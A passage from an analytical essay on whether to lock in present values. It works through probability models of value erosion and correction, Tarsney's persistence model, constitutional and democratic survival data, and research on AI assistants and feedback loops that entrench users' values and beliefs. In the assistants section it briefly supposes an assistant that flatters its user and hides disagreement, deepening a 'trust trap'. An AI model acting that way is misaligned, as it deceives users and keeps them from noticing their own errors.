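A post by Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, is more pessimistic about present values. It compares three kinds of world. In an optimal world, people or AIs pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a fair mixture of reasonable values. In an unguided world, nobody guides events by any particular values. Adelstein guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and that an unguided world has less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. An unguided world would then have less than 1% of the best possible value.

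The post gives no figure for locking in roughly current values, but argues that doing so would probably miss almost all possible value. One reason is that philosophers still disagree about population ethics, and a society that locked in the wrong view would lose nearly all of that value. On the total view, which counts only the total amount of wellbeing, the best future might contain enormous numbers of people with modestly good lives. On a "critical-level" view, which counts an extra life as good only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, that future could be worse than nothing. The best future on the critical-level view might achieve only about 1% of what is possible on the total view.

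These are guesses, and they depend on a fussy moral view. They are compatible with MacAskill's 5–10%, because a 5% chance of an optimal world would by itself make the average 5%.

The post recommends handing important decisions to AI systems that are aligned, well tested and willing to change their values after moral reflection. In a later Forethought piece, *Can AI do philosophy?*, the same author gives "maybe 60% odds" that humanity could in principle build AIs able to find the right answers to important moral questions. But *q* also depends on whether somebody builds such systems in time and whether people then let them decide. If each of these steps has an illustrative 50% chance, this route contributes only 0.15 to *q*.

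A commenter on Forethought's newsletter objected that a small conspiracy could manipulate even a parliament of several AI models, and that making the models smart, virtuous or reflective wouldn't prevent this. Bentham's Bulldog answered that some hand-offs could be very bad, but that the proposal covers only the good kind. The risk of a bad hand-off seems real and is a reason to lower *q*, but it doesn't show that current values would do any better. The commenter also questioned the assumption that future minds will be extremely numerous, since people might instead build a few very large ones. Easygoing views more directly challenge the claim that current values would lose almost everything.

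### Why *p* and *q* tend to move together

Many of the reasons for a high *p* are also reasons for a high *q*. If an easygoing view is correct, present values may be good enough, but so may most values that later people might adopt. If reflection tends to lead people toward moral truth, past reflection has probably brought us closer to it, and future reflection should bring our descendants closer still.

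Suppose a society thinks it equally likely that good values are easy or hard to find. As an illustration, let *p* be 0.6 and *q* be 0.7 if they are easy to find, and let *p* be 0.02 and *q* be 0.1 if they are hard. The averages are 0.31 for *p* and 0.4 for *q*, so the society should stay open if failure is equally bad under either choice. If it then learns that good values are easy to find, it should still stay open, because *q* rises to 0.7 while *p* rises only to 0.6. Someone who updated *p* but left *q* at 0.4 would wrongly recommend lock-in.

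The case for lock-in therefore needs some reason to think that present values are good and that later ones will be worse. The origin of our values might supply one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because of historical accidents, or because they suit industrial economies. If Germany had won the Second World War, for instance, modern values might be much more authoritarian. And if liberal values spread because they made economies productive, they may lose that support once human labour has no economic value. Someone confident in liberal values could conclude that we were lucky to get them and should lock them in. But if we hold these values because of accident or economic usefulness, our holding them is weaker evidence that they are right.

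### Why people eager to lock in may overestimate *p*

Modern people judge history by modern values, so history looks to them like progress towards those values. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow an image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter to illustrate this. Several friends on a beach each see the setting sun's reflection as a line across the water pointing straight at them, and each could feel lucky to be standing in just the right place.

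Real moral progress may also have come from a process that can't correct every wrong. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do that, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. People could also design digital minds that never complain. A society that trusts its record of answering complaints may therefore be overconfident about how it treats those who don't complain.

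Williams gives two examples from American law. In 1861 Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently prevented the federal government from abolishing slavery, but the states never ratified it. The Eighteenth Amendment later wrote a ban on alcohol into the Constitution itself instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. Legislators who had seen Prohibition in practice would therefore need a new amendment to end it. Williams regards this as hubris and recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

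Selection also matters when several groups could each lock in their values alone, because the group that acts will tend to be the one with the highest estimate of its own *p*. Suppose ten groups all have values that fall below the threshold, and each independently has a 10% chance of overestimating *p* by enough to go ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A group that finds itself more confident than its equally well-informed rivals should therefore lower its estimate before acting on it.

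## Erosion and recovery as yearly chances

A two-state model can represent an open society that loses good values and regains them many times. In any year, near-optimal values either prevail or do not. Society loses them with a yearly chance δ, the erosion rate, and regains them with a yearly chance *c*, the correction rate. Both chances are constant, so the past affects the future only through the current state.

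This model uses standard mathematics, but its application to lock-in is illustrative. The textbook chapter *Markov Processes* introduces the method using the example of countries that are either democracies or dictatorships, and explains why a trend towards democracy would probably slow down before it reached every country.

### The chance of good values in year *t*

Let *g*(*t*) be the chance that near-optimal values are in charge after *t* years. It starts at *p*. Each year erosion removes δ*g*, and correction adds *c*(1 − *g*), so the yearly change is *c* − (*c* + δ)*g*. The two flows cancel when *g* equals *c*/(*c* + δ), which is the long-run level. Any gap between *g* and that level closes at the rate *c* + δ, which gives:

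*g*(*t*) = *c*/(*c* + δ) + [*p* − *c*/(*c* + δ)] × e^(−(*c* + δ)*t*)

Suppose *c* is 0.1% a year and δ is 0.4%. The long-run level is then 0.1/0.5 = 0.20, and any gap from that level halves in about 139 years. The table shows one open society that starts above the long-run level and one that starts below it.

| Years from now | *g* if *p* = 0.5 | *g* if *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
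| 50 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After 1,000 years it hardly matters how good the society's values were at the start.

### When lock-in wins

A perfect lock-in stops both erosion and correction, so the chance of having near-optimal values stays at *p* forever. Its advantage over an open future in year *t* is:

*p* − *g*(*t*) = [*p* − *c*/(*c* + δ)] × [1 − e^(−(*c* + δ)*t*)]

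The second bracket is positive in every year after the start. Lock-in is therefore better in every future year if *p* is above *c*/(*c* + δ) and worse if *p* is below it. With the rates given earlier, the threshold is 0.20.

If each year adds its own amount of value regardless of what came before, the threshold is the same whether someone cares about the next century or the next billion years, and it is the same at any discount rate. The discount rate changes only how much is at stake. If *p* is 0.5, lock-in raises the weighted average chance of having good values by 0.25 at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, by 0.10 at 1%, and by 0.03 at 5%.

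The horizon matters again if mistaken values do more harm when locked in. Suppose a year under mistaken values is worth 0 in an open society and −0.5 under lock-in. Over a very long horizon, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.47. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, it is 0.60 because the early years count for more. In those years, the open society is almost as likely as the locked-in one to have good values, and mistaken values do less harm there. The model leaves out small cumulative changes in values and the option of locking in later, after learning more.

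The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two rates. If both rates were a hundred times slower, the threshold would still be 0.20, but an open society would take a hundred times as long to approach it. If the rates are equal, the threshold is 0.5.

At one extreme, *c* is zero and society never recovers good values once it loses them. The threshold is then also zero, so even a society with a *p* of 1% should lock in its values, provided that a failed lock-in is no worse than a failed open future. If its values do happen to be good, staying open would eventually lose them. At the other extreme, δ is zero and good values are permanent once found. An open society will then eventually find and keep them, so the threshold is 1. Much of the disagreement about lock-in may come from people who picture one of these extremes, with some thinking of erosion, such as a fascist takeover, and others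 of correction, such as the abolition of slavery.

### Lock-ins that fail

Real lock-ins may break. Suppose one breaks after 100 years, and erosion and correction then resume at their usual rates. The society follows the path it would have followed without the lock-in, but 100 years late. With *p* at 0.5, its chance of having good values in year 200 is 0.38, compared with 0.31 if it had stayed open and 0.50 if the lock-in had held. A fragile lock-in therefore gains less than a perfect one when *p* is above the threshold and loses less when *p* is below it, but the threshold stays the same. This is also true of an arrangement that slows erosion and correction by the same factor.

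However, good and bad lock-ins may not be equally fragile. Suppose bad lock-ins break with chance *k* and good ones never do. If we ignore the delay, the threshold becomes (1 − *k*)*L*/(1 − *kL*), where *L* is the long-run level *c*/(*c* + δ). With *L* at 0.20 and *k* at one half, the threshold falls to 0.11. If instead half of the good lock-ins break and none of the bad ones do, it rises to 0.33. The second case seems quite possible, since a tyranny may defend itself more ruthlessly than a tolerant regime.

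### Tarsney's model of persistence

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney uses yearly chances to model how long a deliberate improvement to the world lasts. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on our effects on the far future, and Tarsney examines the objection that nobody can predictably have such effects. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might help civilisation survive the next 1,000 years, and Tarsney counts the benefits only after that.

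What he calls "exogenous nullifying events" can then erase the difference that the research made. A negative event, such as a self-destructive war, ends civilisation even if the research had saved it. A positive event, such as the evolution of another intelligent species, replaces civilisation even if the research had failed. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the money worked. If these events happen at a combined rate *r*, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*). The value of the research is:

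Δ × ∫ *v*(*t*) e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here Δ is the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years (Tarsney writes this as *p*), and *v*(*t*) is the value of having a civilisation in year *t*. The integral runs over the years until the universe, or the solar system, can no longer support intelligent life.

Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for 1,000 years, the chance of surviving would rise by only one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance by Δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

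He models *v*(*t*) in two ways. In the "cubic growth" model, people start settling other stars in the year 3022 and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, so the volume they can reach grows with the cube of time. There are an average of 300 million people per star. In the "steady state" model, civilisation never leaves the solar system and produces as much value each year as it does today, for up to 500 million years. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

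| Nullifying events per year (*r*) | Cubic growth | Steady state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 47 million | 0.012 |

The research does more good when *r* is below 0.000135 a year in the cubic model, or below 0.000000012 in the steady state model. The two columns differ because only the cubic model assumes growth. The integral of *t*³e^(−*rt*) is 6/*r*⁴, so making nullifying events ten times rarer can multiply the value of the research by 10,000, compared with only about ten without growth.

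Less pessimistic inputs considerably strengthen the case for the research in the steady state model. If Δ is one in ten billion and the future solar system supports a hundred times today's value, the research beats the health programmes as long as *r* is below about 0.006. Uncertainty about the model and about *r* also favours the research. Someone who gives the cubic model a one in a thousand chance of being true and, if it is true, gives *r* a one in a thousand chance of being at most one in a million, should value the research at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

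### What carries over to lock-in

Tarsney's *r* corresponds to *c* + δ in the two-state model, where correction (at rate *c*) is the positive nullifying event and erosion (at rate δ) is the negative one. If a campaign raises today's chance of good values by Δ and society stays open, it raises the chance in year *t* by Δe^(−(*c* + δ)*t*). The sum of the two rates therefore determines how long an improvement lasts in an open society, while their ratio determines whether to lock values in.

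At a combined rate of 0.5% a year, improvements don't last long enough to benefit from growth. If good values were worth as much as having a civilisation at all, a campaign with Tarsney's Δ would be worth about three millionths as much as the health programmes under his cubic formula. He suspects that *r* is higher for values and institutions than for survival, because people can undo a reform or achieve it later anyway. But he also allows that some features of society may have several stable states, and that we could influence these features now if we knew which they were.

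His model takes *r* as given, but lock-in is meant to lower it. His numerical thresholds don't apply here either, because they compare pandemic research with health spending. The growth assumption does apply, but it affects only the size of the stakes. If most value lies millions of years away, lock-in gains or loses nearly the full difference between *p* and *c*/(*c* + δ), but the threshold doesn't change.

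Tarsney also notes in a footnote that uncertainty about *r* makes the effective rate fall over time, because a long period without nullifying events is evidence that they are rare. Similar uncertainty about *c* and δ can make the lock-in decision depend on the time horizon again. Suppose *p* is 0.5 and two illustrative cases are equally likely. In one, *c* is 0.7% and δ is 0.3%, so an open society improves fairly quickly towards 0.7. In the other, *c* is 0.01% and δ is 0.09%, so it declines slowly towards 0.1. After 100 years, the open society is ahead on average by about four percentage points, because the improvement has mostly happened and the decline has barely begun. After 2,000 years, the locked-in society is ahead by about seven points.

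### Measured rates of loss and recovery

Constitutions are useful evidence here because their drafters usually want them to last. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) studied 792 constitutions that independent states adopted between 1789 and 2006. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half were likely to have ended by age 18, and only 19% were likely to reach 50. If the yearly chance of ending is constant, these survival figures imply that it is between 3% and 4%.

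*The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, gives constitutions a median life of 19 years. An extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) says the yearly risk of a constitution ending peaks at about 2.7% at age 15 and falls to about 2% by age 50. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because if the risk never rose above 2.7%, half of all constitutions would last at least 25 years. Both sources still imply a yearly risk of a few per cent.

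Design seems to make a large difference to how long a constitution lasts. Elkins and colleagues estimate that a constitution that is easy to amend has a 70% chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. If the yearly chance of ending is constant, it is about 0.7% for the first and 4% for the second. But a constitution can survive while its content changes, so these estimates don't show that flexible rules protect values better than rigid ones. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions but used amendments to remove limits on their own re-election.

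A constitution can also be replaced without much change in how a country is governed. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and, according to the same study, remained authoritarian throughout. Chile, by contrast, moved from dictatorship to democracy under the constitution that Pinochet had commissioned. So how long a constitution lasts is a poor measure of how long the values behind it last.

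Data on democracy are more useful because they include recoveries as well as losses. *Democratic Transitions* (Epstein, Bates and colleagues, 2004) sorts countries into autocracies, partial democracies and full democracies for each year from 1955 to 2000. In an average year, 1.9% of full democracies, 2.5% of autocracies and about 8% of partial democracies changed category. *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes* (Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, 2014) shows how to turn such rates into long-run shares of each kind of regime, much as *c*/(*c* + δ) does for two states. If Epstein and colleagues' rates stayed constant, full democracies would eventually make up about 39% of countries. Someone who treats full democracy as the good state could use 0.39 as the threshold.

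But the rates change over time, and transitions towards democracy became more common late in that period. Recovery also seems to depend on how recently a country lost its democracy. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy, reports that 46% of the declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2023 led to a breakdown that the country then reversed, in most cases within about five years of the start of the decline. At 2.5% a year, only about 12% of autocracies would stop being autocracies within five years. Perhaps recovery is easier while people still remember the old institutions and the new rulers are not yet secure. The two-state model leaves this out, since it gives a society the same chance of recovery one year after a loss as 1,000 years after.

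Erosion rates can also change greatly over time within one country. A model published by Good Authority, a politics site, put the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in the United States as high as almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. The 2016 estimate may have been too low. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that older theories and closer attention to history would have revealed the risk of backsliding, particularly in the United States.

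Only rough estimates exist for private institutions and individuals. Philip Trammell took what he called a cursory look at foundations from the past thousand years that had clear values and were meant to last. He tentatively estimated that 0.5% of them lost either their values or their assets each year. Small informal samples suggest that about 10% of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, stop giving or reduce their involvement each year. The rate seems closer to 2% among those with the strongest social ties to the movement. Many who leave do so early, so applying the first few years' rate to a whole lifetime would overstate the total loss.

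### Why past rates may not apply to societies with advanced AI

None of these studies measures near-optimal values. If no society has ever held such values, history contains no cases of erosion from which to estimate δ and can at most put an upper bound on *c*. If *c* for the world as a whole had been a constant 0.06% a year or more, the chance that no society would reach near-optimal values in 5,000 years of recorded history would be 5% or less. Anyone who thinks no society has held such values should probably also have a low *p*, by Williams's inductive argument.

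Advanced AI could also change the yearly chances of erosion and recovery. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that constant change in the past is weak evidence of constant change in the future. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. AI could weaken many of the forces that ended past regimes. New inventions might also stop upsetting established values if society eventually discovers nearly everything it can.

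MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The expected fall would be the same if there were a one-third chance that this century settles the future's value completely and a two-thirds chance that it settles nothing. By contrast, if *c* + δ stayed at its historical 0.5% a year, knowing whether society had good values in 2100 would remove less than one part in 20,000 of the variance in whether it had them in 3100. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, but anyone who accepts it has to expect the rates to fall sharply in at least some futures.

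Lower rates don't by themselves raise or lower the threshold, because the forces that erode good values also correct bad ones. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suggests that moral progress may work similarly. If so, people who live indefinitely, or design their successors to share their views, would protect both good and bad values. The example rates are 0.1% for correction and 0.4% for erosion, which give a threshold of 0.20. If longer lives or designed successors made correction a hundred times slower and erosion ten times slower, the threshold would fall to about 0.02. If they instead made erosion a hundred times slower and correction ten times slower, it would rise to about 0.71.

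## Gradual drift and a moving target

The two-state model treats erosion as a yearly chance of losing good values all at once. But values can also change slightly in each generation, so that no single year looks like a loss. The best time to lock them in then depends on how quickly people learn compared with how quickly their aims move apart.

### Deciding now or passing the decision on

A master's thesis in economics, which its author summarised on the EA Forum, models this choice. In each of a finite number of periods, one generation either makes an irreversible decision or passes it to the next. The last generation has to decide. For example, a government may want to make a large, irreversible investment in climate technology. If it waits, further research might reveal a better option, but a movement that doubts climate change may win the next election and abandon the goal.

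The best decision for a generation depends on facts about the world and on its preferences. Each generation knows more than the one before but wants something slightly different. Losses in the thesis are quadratic, so a decision twice as far from a generation's ideal is four times as bad for it.

A simplified version, with illustrative numbers, shows how this works. Each period reveals some of the facts and removes σ² from the variance of what remains unknown. Preferences move a distance *d* in the same direction each period. (Here *d* is a distance, not the value of a failed open future.) For the first generation, the net benefit of waiting *T* periods is:

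σ²*T* − *d*²*T*²

The first term grows in proportion to time because each period removes the same amount of variance. The second term grows with the square of time because the later decision-maker's preferences have drifted by *dT*, and the loss is the square of that distance. The best delay is therefore σ²/(2*d*²), and a delay of σ²/*d*² or more is no better than deciding immediately. If σ² is 3.5 and *d* is 1, the best delay is 1.75 periods and the break-even delay is 3.5. Doubling the speed of drift would cut both delays to a quarter.

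If preferences take random steps, each with variance τ², instead of moving steadily in one direction, the expected loss from waiting *T* periods is τ²*T*, and the net benefit is (σ² − τ²)*T*. Waiting is then worthwhile exactly when σ² is larger than τ², however long the delay.

According to the thesis, the conclusions also depend on the quadratic losses. With linear utility, either the first generation decides at once or every generation passes the decision on until the last. Similarly, if the gains from learning and the losses from drift both grew in proportion to time, every extra period would have the same net effect, so no intermediate delay could be best.

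The thesis also excludes moral progress, since it treats all preferences as equally valid. In the simplified version, the first generation judges later ones entirely by its own present values. If it would endorse half of each change in values on reflection and counted only the other half as a loss, its best delay would rise from 1.75 periods to 7.

### How later generations' freedom brings the decision forward

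The first generation can choose the date of the decision only if later generations cooperate. Suppose there are ten periods, with σ² at 3.5 and *d* at 1 as before. The table shows how a generation values passing the decision on, compared with deciding for itself.

| Periods until somebody decides | Gain from learning | Loss from drift | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
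| 3 | 10.5 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 | −2 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 25 | −7.5 |

Generation 1 would most like the decision to be made in period 3. We can find when it is actually made by working backwards from generation 10, which has to decide. Generations 7, 8 and 9 each do better by leaving the decision to generation 10, since it is at most three periods away. Generation 6 would have to wait four periods, which is too long, so it would decide for itself. By the same reasoning, generations 3, 4 and 5 would leave the decision to generation 6, but generation 2 would not wait that long. Generation 1 therefore leaves the decision to generation 2, which makes it one period earlier than generation 1 would like.

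All ten generations would prefer a decision in period 3. Generation 1 would gain 0.5, generation 2 would gain 2.5, and every later generation would get a better-informed decision from people whose preferences were closer to its own. But nobody can rely on generation 3 to decide, because once in charge it does better by leaving the decision to generation 6. Generation 2 therefore acts early to prevent a much later decision. Generation 1 would decide immediately if there were nine periods instead of ten, and generation 3 would decide if there were eleven. Real societies rarely face such a precise deadline, so the exact dates matter less than the incentive to act early.

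O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, find the same logic within a single person's life. They study someone who must do a task exactly once and can't commit in advance to when. People who foresee their own future lapses act sooner than people who don't, because expecting to give in at the end can lead them to give in earlier, and this can "unwind" back towards the start. The paper is about impatience, but foresight has a similar effect when values drift. If every generation in the example wrongly assumed that its successors would share its preferences, each would pass the decision on, expecting a short delay, until generation 10 decided. Generation 1 would then be 49.5 units worse off than if it had decided immediately.

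The thesis suggests that taxes and subsidies across generations could prevent decisions from coming too early. In the example, generation 3 would need at least 1.5 to make up for deciding instead of passing the decision on. Generations 1 and 2 would together gain 3 from a decision in period 3, so they could afford to pay. But the payment has to depend on what generation 3 does, and something has to stop generation 3 from taking the money and waiting anyway. A society that could guarantee this would already have some power to bind its successors.

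A social planner who counted every generation's losses equally would wait even longer. If all the facts are known by period 10, the planner would decide in period 7, which leads to less than half the total loss of deciding in period 2. The thesis notes, however, that an earlier decision may be better if preferences vary widely at first and later converge, because it accommodates the early generations.

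Preferences may also vary around a stable average instead of drifting away from it. In this version of the thesis, a generation passes the decision on only if its preferences are close enough to the average. Suppose there are two generations, learning is again worth 3.5, and preferences differ from the average by a normally distributed amount with variance 1. The first generation decides for itself if its preferences are more than about 1.6 standard deviations from the average, which happens about 11% of the time. Irreversible decisions will therefore tend to come from generations with unusual values, much as the most overconfident of several rival groups is the most likely to act.

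### Steady drift and sudden loss

Philip Trammell commented on the EA Forum summary that steady drift might call for much faster action than he had assumed. In his own work on when philanthropists should give, he had modelled value drift as an addition to the discount rate, representing the yearly chance that the philanthropists or their heirs would spend the money on worthless things. Waiting is then better whenever learning and investment returns outweigh this risk and the other drawbacks of delay. But if values are certain to change a little each year, waiting can become a slippery slope, because each year people with slightly different values decide whether to wait again.

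Steady drift and the risk of sudden loss can have very different costs over time, even if their expected costs are the same in the first year. Suppose learning is worth 3.5 a year to each of two funds. One faces steady drift that costs its founder 1 in the first year. The other faces a 1% yearly chance of a total loss worth 100, which is also an expected cost of 1 in the first year. After ten years, each fund has gained 35 from learning, but steady drift has cost 100, while the expected cost of sudden loss is only about 9.6.

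The founder of the second fund can also trust any heirs who still hold the original values to make the choice the founder would have made. Under steady drift, every heir is a slightly less reliable judge of when to stop. Historical rates of loss may not reflect this danger. For example, a record of when foundations abandoned their values or lost their assets can leave out a foundation whose purpose changed a little every decade.

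### When the right values change

In the models so far, the target is fixed, and waiting is risky because people may move away from it. The target can also move. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an ageing population and the shift from farming to industry, both of which changed what people needed from their social norms. A society that locked in the norms best suited to its circumstances could be badly adapted a century later, even though its *p* was close to 1 at the time.

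Suppose the best values move at a constant speed *v*. A society that locks in exactly the right values is *vt* away from them after *t* years. An open society that closes a fraction *w* of the remaining gap each year settles at a constant distance of *v*/*w*. If *w* is 0.05, the open society is always 20 years behind the best values, so the locked-in society does better for the first 20 years and worse after that.

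A supporter of lock-in could reply that only fairly specific norms go out of date. A commitment to prevent suffering, for example, might remain right in any circumstances, even though the best ways to do so would change. This seems a good reason to lock in broad aims rather than detailed rules. But somebody has to interpret a broad aim in each new situation, and those interpretations can also drift.

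### Assistants that learn from the past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, who work at Google DeepMind, published their model in July 2026. It describes a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. People learn from their circumstances, while each assistant learns what its user has valued and pulls the user back towards that picture. Let *x* be the user's values, *m* the assistant's picture of them and *E* the values best suited to current circumstances. Leaving out social influence and random exploration, the equations are:

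- Change in *x* = α(*m* − *x*) + *w*(*E* − *x*)
- Change in *m* = λ(*x* − *m*)

The learning rate, λ, is how quickly the assistant updates its picture. The "alignment strength", α, is how strongly the assistant influences the user towards that picture. The three researchers acknowledge that this isn't the usual meaning of alignment, and "influence" might be a clearer name.

When *E* moves at a constant speed *v*, the user's values eventually trail it by (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ). With the model's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1 and *w* is 0.05, so users are 40 steps behind. They would be 20 steps behind without the assistant's pull, and 220 if the assistant learned ten times more slowly. A very influential assistant therefore does less damage if it updates quickly.

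Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under constant drift, every increase in α reduces the combined performance of user and assistant. The proof is correct, but the result depends heavily on what the model includes. In the model, the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them settles at *v*/λ, whatever α is, so in the long run stronger alignment holds people back without making them trust or use the assistant more. A model in which influential assistants also helped users notice mistakes could easily produce a different result.

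They also simulate 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, whose values have 60 dimensions. A larger α lowers final utility when the best values drift and slows recovery when they suddenly jump. After one very large jump, a population with α at 0.1 recovers quickly, while one with α at 0.5 remains badly adapted. People in the second population keep using their assistants because they still agree with them, even though both are out of touch with the users' circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". An assistant that flatters its user could make the trap harder to escape by hiding any disagreement.

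However, this is a delay rather than permanent lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the equations are always stable, so if the best values stop moving, users eventually reach them. With the default settings, the gap halves about every 14 steps without the assistant's pull, every 32 with α at 0.1, and every 89 with α at 0.5.

A fixed anchor has a worse effect than the assistant's picture, which is an anchor that moves with the user. In one extension of the model, developers also tie every assistant to a constitution that never changes. Tomašev and colleagues show that this can pull different communities towards the same values even if those communities never meet. The same equations imply that if the best values keep moving, users never catch up. If the constitution pulls on each assistant as strongly as its user does, and the other settings keep their default values, users' values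 move half as fast as the best values, and the distance between them grows without limit.

Another extension lets institutions follow what people value, so when people's values change more slowly, institutions do too. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions respond at an illustrative rate of 0.05, social change slows to half its original speed without the assistants' pull and to a third of its original speed with it. People then appear better adapted. Their lag falls from 40 steps' worth of the original drift to about 13, because the standard is moving more slowly. A society could therefore seem content with its institutions partly because both had stopped changing.

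Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the assistant's influence when a user is far from the best values, while also making the assistant learn faster. Weakening its influence alone isn't enough, because the assistant keeps its outdated picture and later pulls the user back. The remedy requires measuring how far the user is from the best values, and they admit that developers would need indirect signals for this. People who disagree about lock-in would probably also disagree about which signals to use.

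### What the moving target leaves out

Tomašev and colleagues state that they make no prescriptive ethical claims. In their model, the best values are the ones that work well in current circumstances, and they note that resisting some social changes may be morally necessary. If a society began to reward cruelty, people in the model would do better by becoming crueller. Holding on to old values could then protect human rights, and users who were 40 steps behind would decline 40 steps later.

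So we can't tell from the model whether lock-in is good without separately judging whether change is likely to be for the better. They see a connection with Pettigrew's weighted average of past, present and future selves, since an assistant that learns only from a user's history gives future selves no weight. But Pettigrew's proposal doesn't imply that future selves are always right, and we can give them some weight and still resist a change that seems terrible.

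The model also has a fixed population, with no births or deaths, so Tomašev and colleagues consider it reasonable only for periods within a generation. This seriously limits its use for questions about lock-in over centuries.

### Beliefs that become fixed without anyone choosing it

A society that decides to stay open may still lose its ability to change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that AI systems could gradually entrench false beliefs by learning people's opinions and repeating them back. They define lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, a narrower definition than that of Finnveden and colleagues.

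In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone makes a new, imperfect measurement in each round. People tell the AI what they now believe, and the AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. This makes them more confident, and the AI learns from their more confident beliefs in the next round.

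Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. (Neither is the learning rate in the Google DeepMind model.) When the AI's confidence passes through everyone and returns, its size is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. The critical threshold is:

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

Below this threshold, each repetition adds less than the last. At 0.9, for example, the AI ends up counting its own evidence about ten times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), but new measurements still matter and everyone eventually reaches the truth. Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence grows at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no influence, and the group settles on a wrong answer with probability 1. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to cross the threshold.

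The weights may shrink as the number of users grows, which would make this less alarming for an AI with hundreds of millions of users. Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private discussion with five friends. If the AI averaged people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1), and the condition for lock-in would be λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI's belief more than their own.

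The locked-in answer also may not be far wrong. It depends mostly on early measurements, and the average of many independent measurements can be quite accurate. The danger seems greater when people start with the same bias, as they often do on moral questions. The model assumes that there is a true answer and that evidence about it keeps arriving. If there are no moral facts, a population can still lose variety in its values, but it can't converge on a false value in the model's sense.

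Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority. The authority, played by the same model, formed its view from theirs. On all four topics, including population decline and American campaign finance, opinions converged near one end of the range. This shows the loop can remove disagreement, at least among copies of a single model. However, the simulations introduced no new evidence, so they don't test whether people would ignore it.

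The researchers then looked for signs of the same process in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages over a year. Variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo, but the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version came out. When the researchers followed individual heavy users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence preliminary.

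Later research is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety in the stories they revised, while groups that included humans kept a better balance between variety and creativity. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds that researchers have not yet studied the full loop in which AI makes people's work more uniform and that work then trains the next AI.

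Training may partly prevent the double-counting. In simulations, *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to give less weight to reports that merely repeated earlier ones. This reduced the drift caused by repetition, and two related errors, by an average of 65% to 91%, depending on the model and the measure.

The two-state model can include unplanned lock-in, for example as a 0.5% yearly chance that an open society becomes permanently stuck with whatever values it then holds. With the earlier rates of 0.1% for correction and 0.4% for erosion, the threshold stays at 0.20, but the choice matters less. If *p* is 0.5, the open society's long-run chance of having good values is 0.35 instead of 0.20, because it may get stuck before it loses them.

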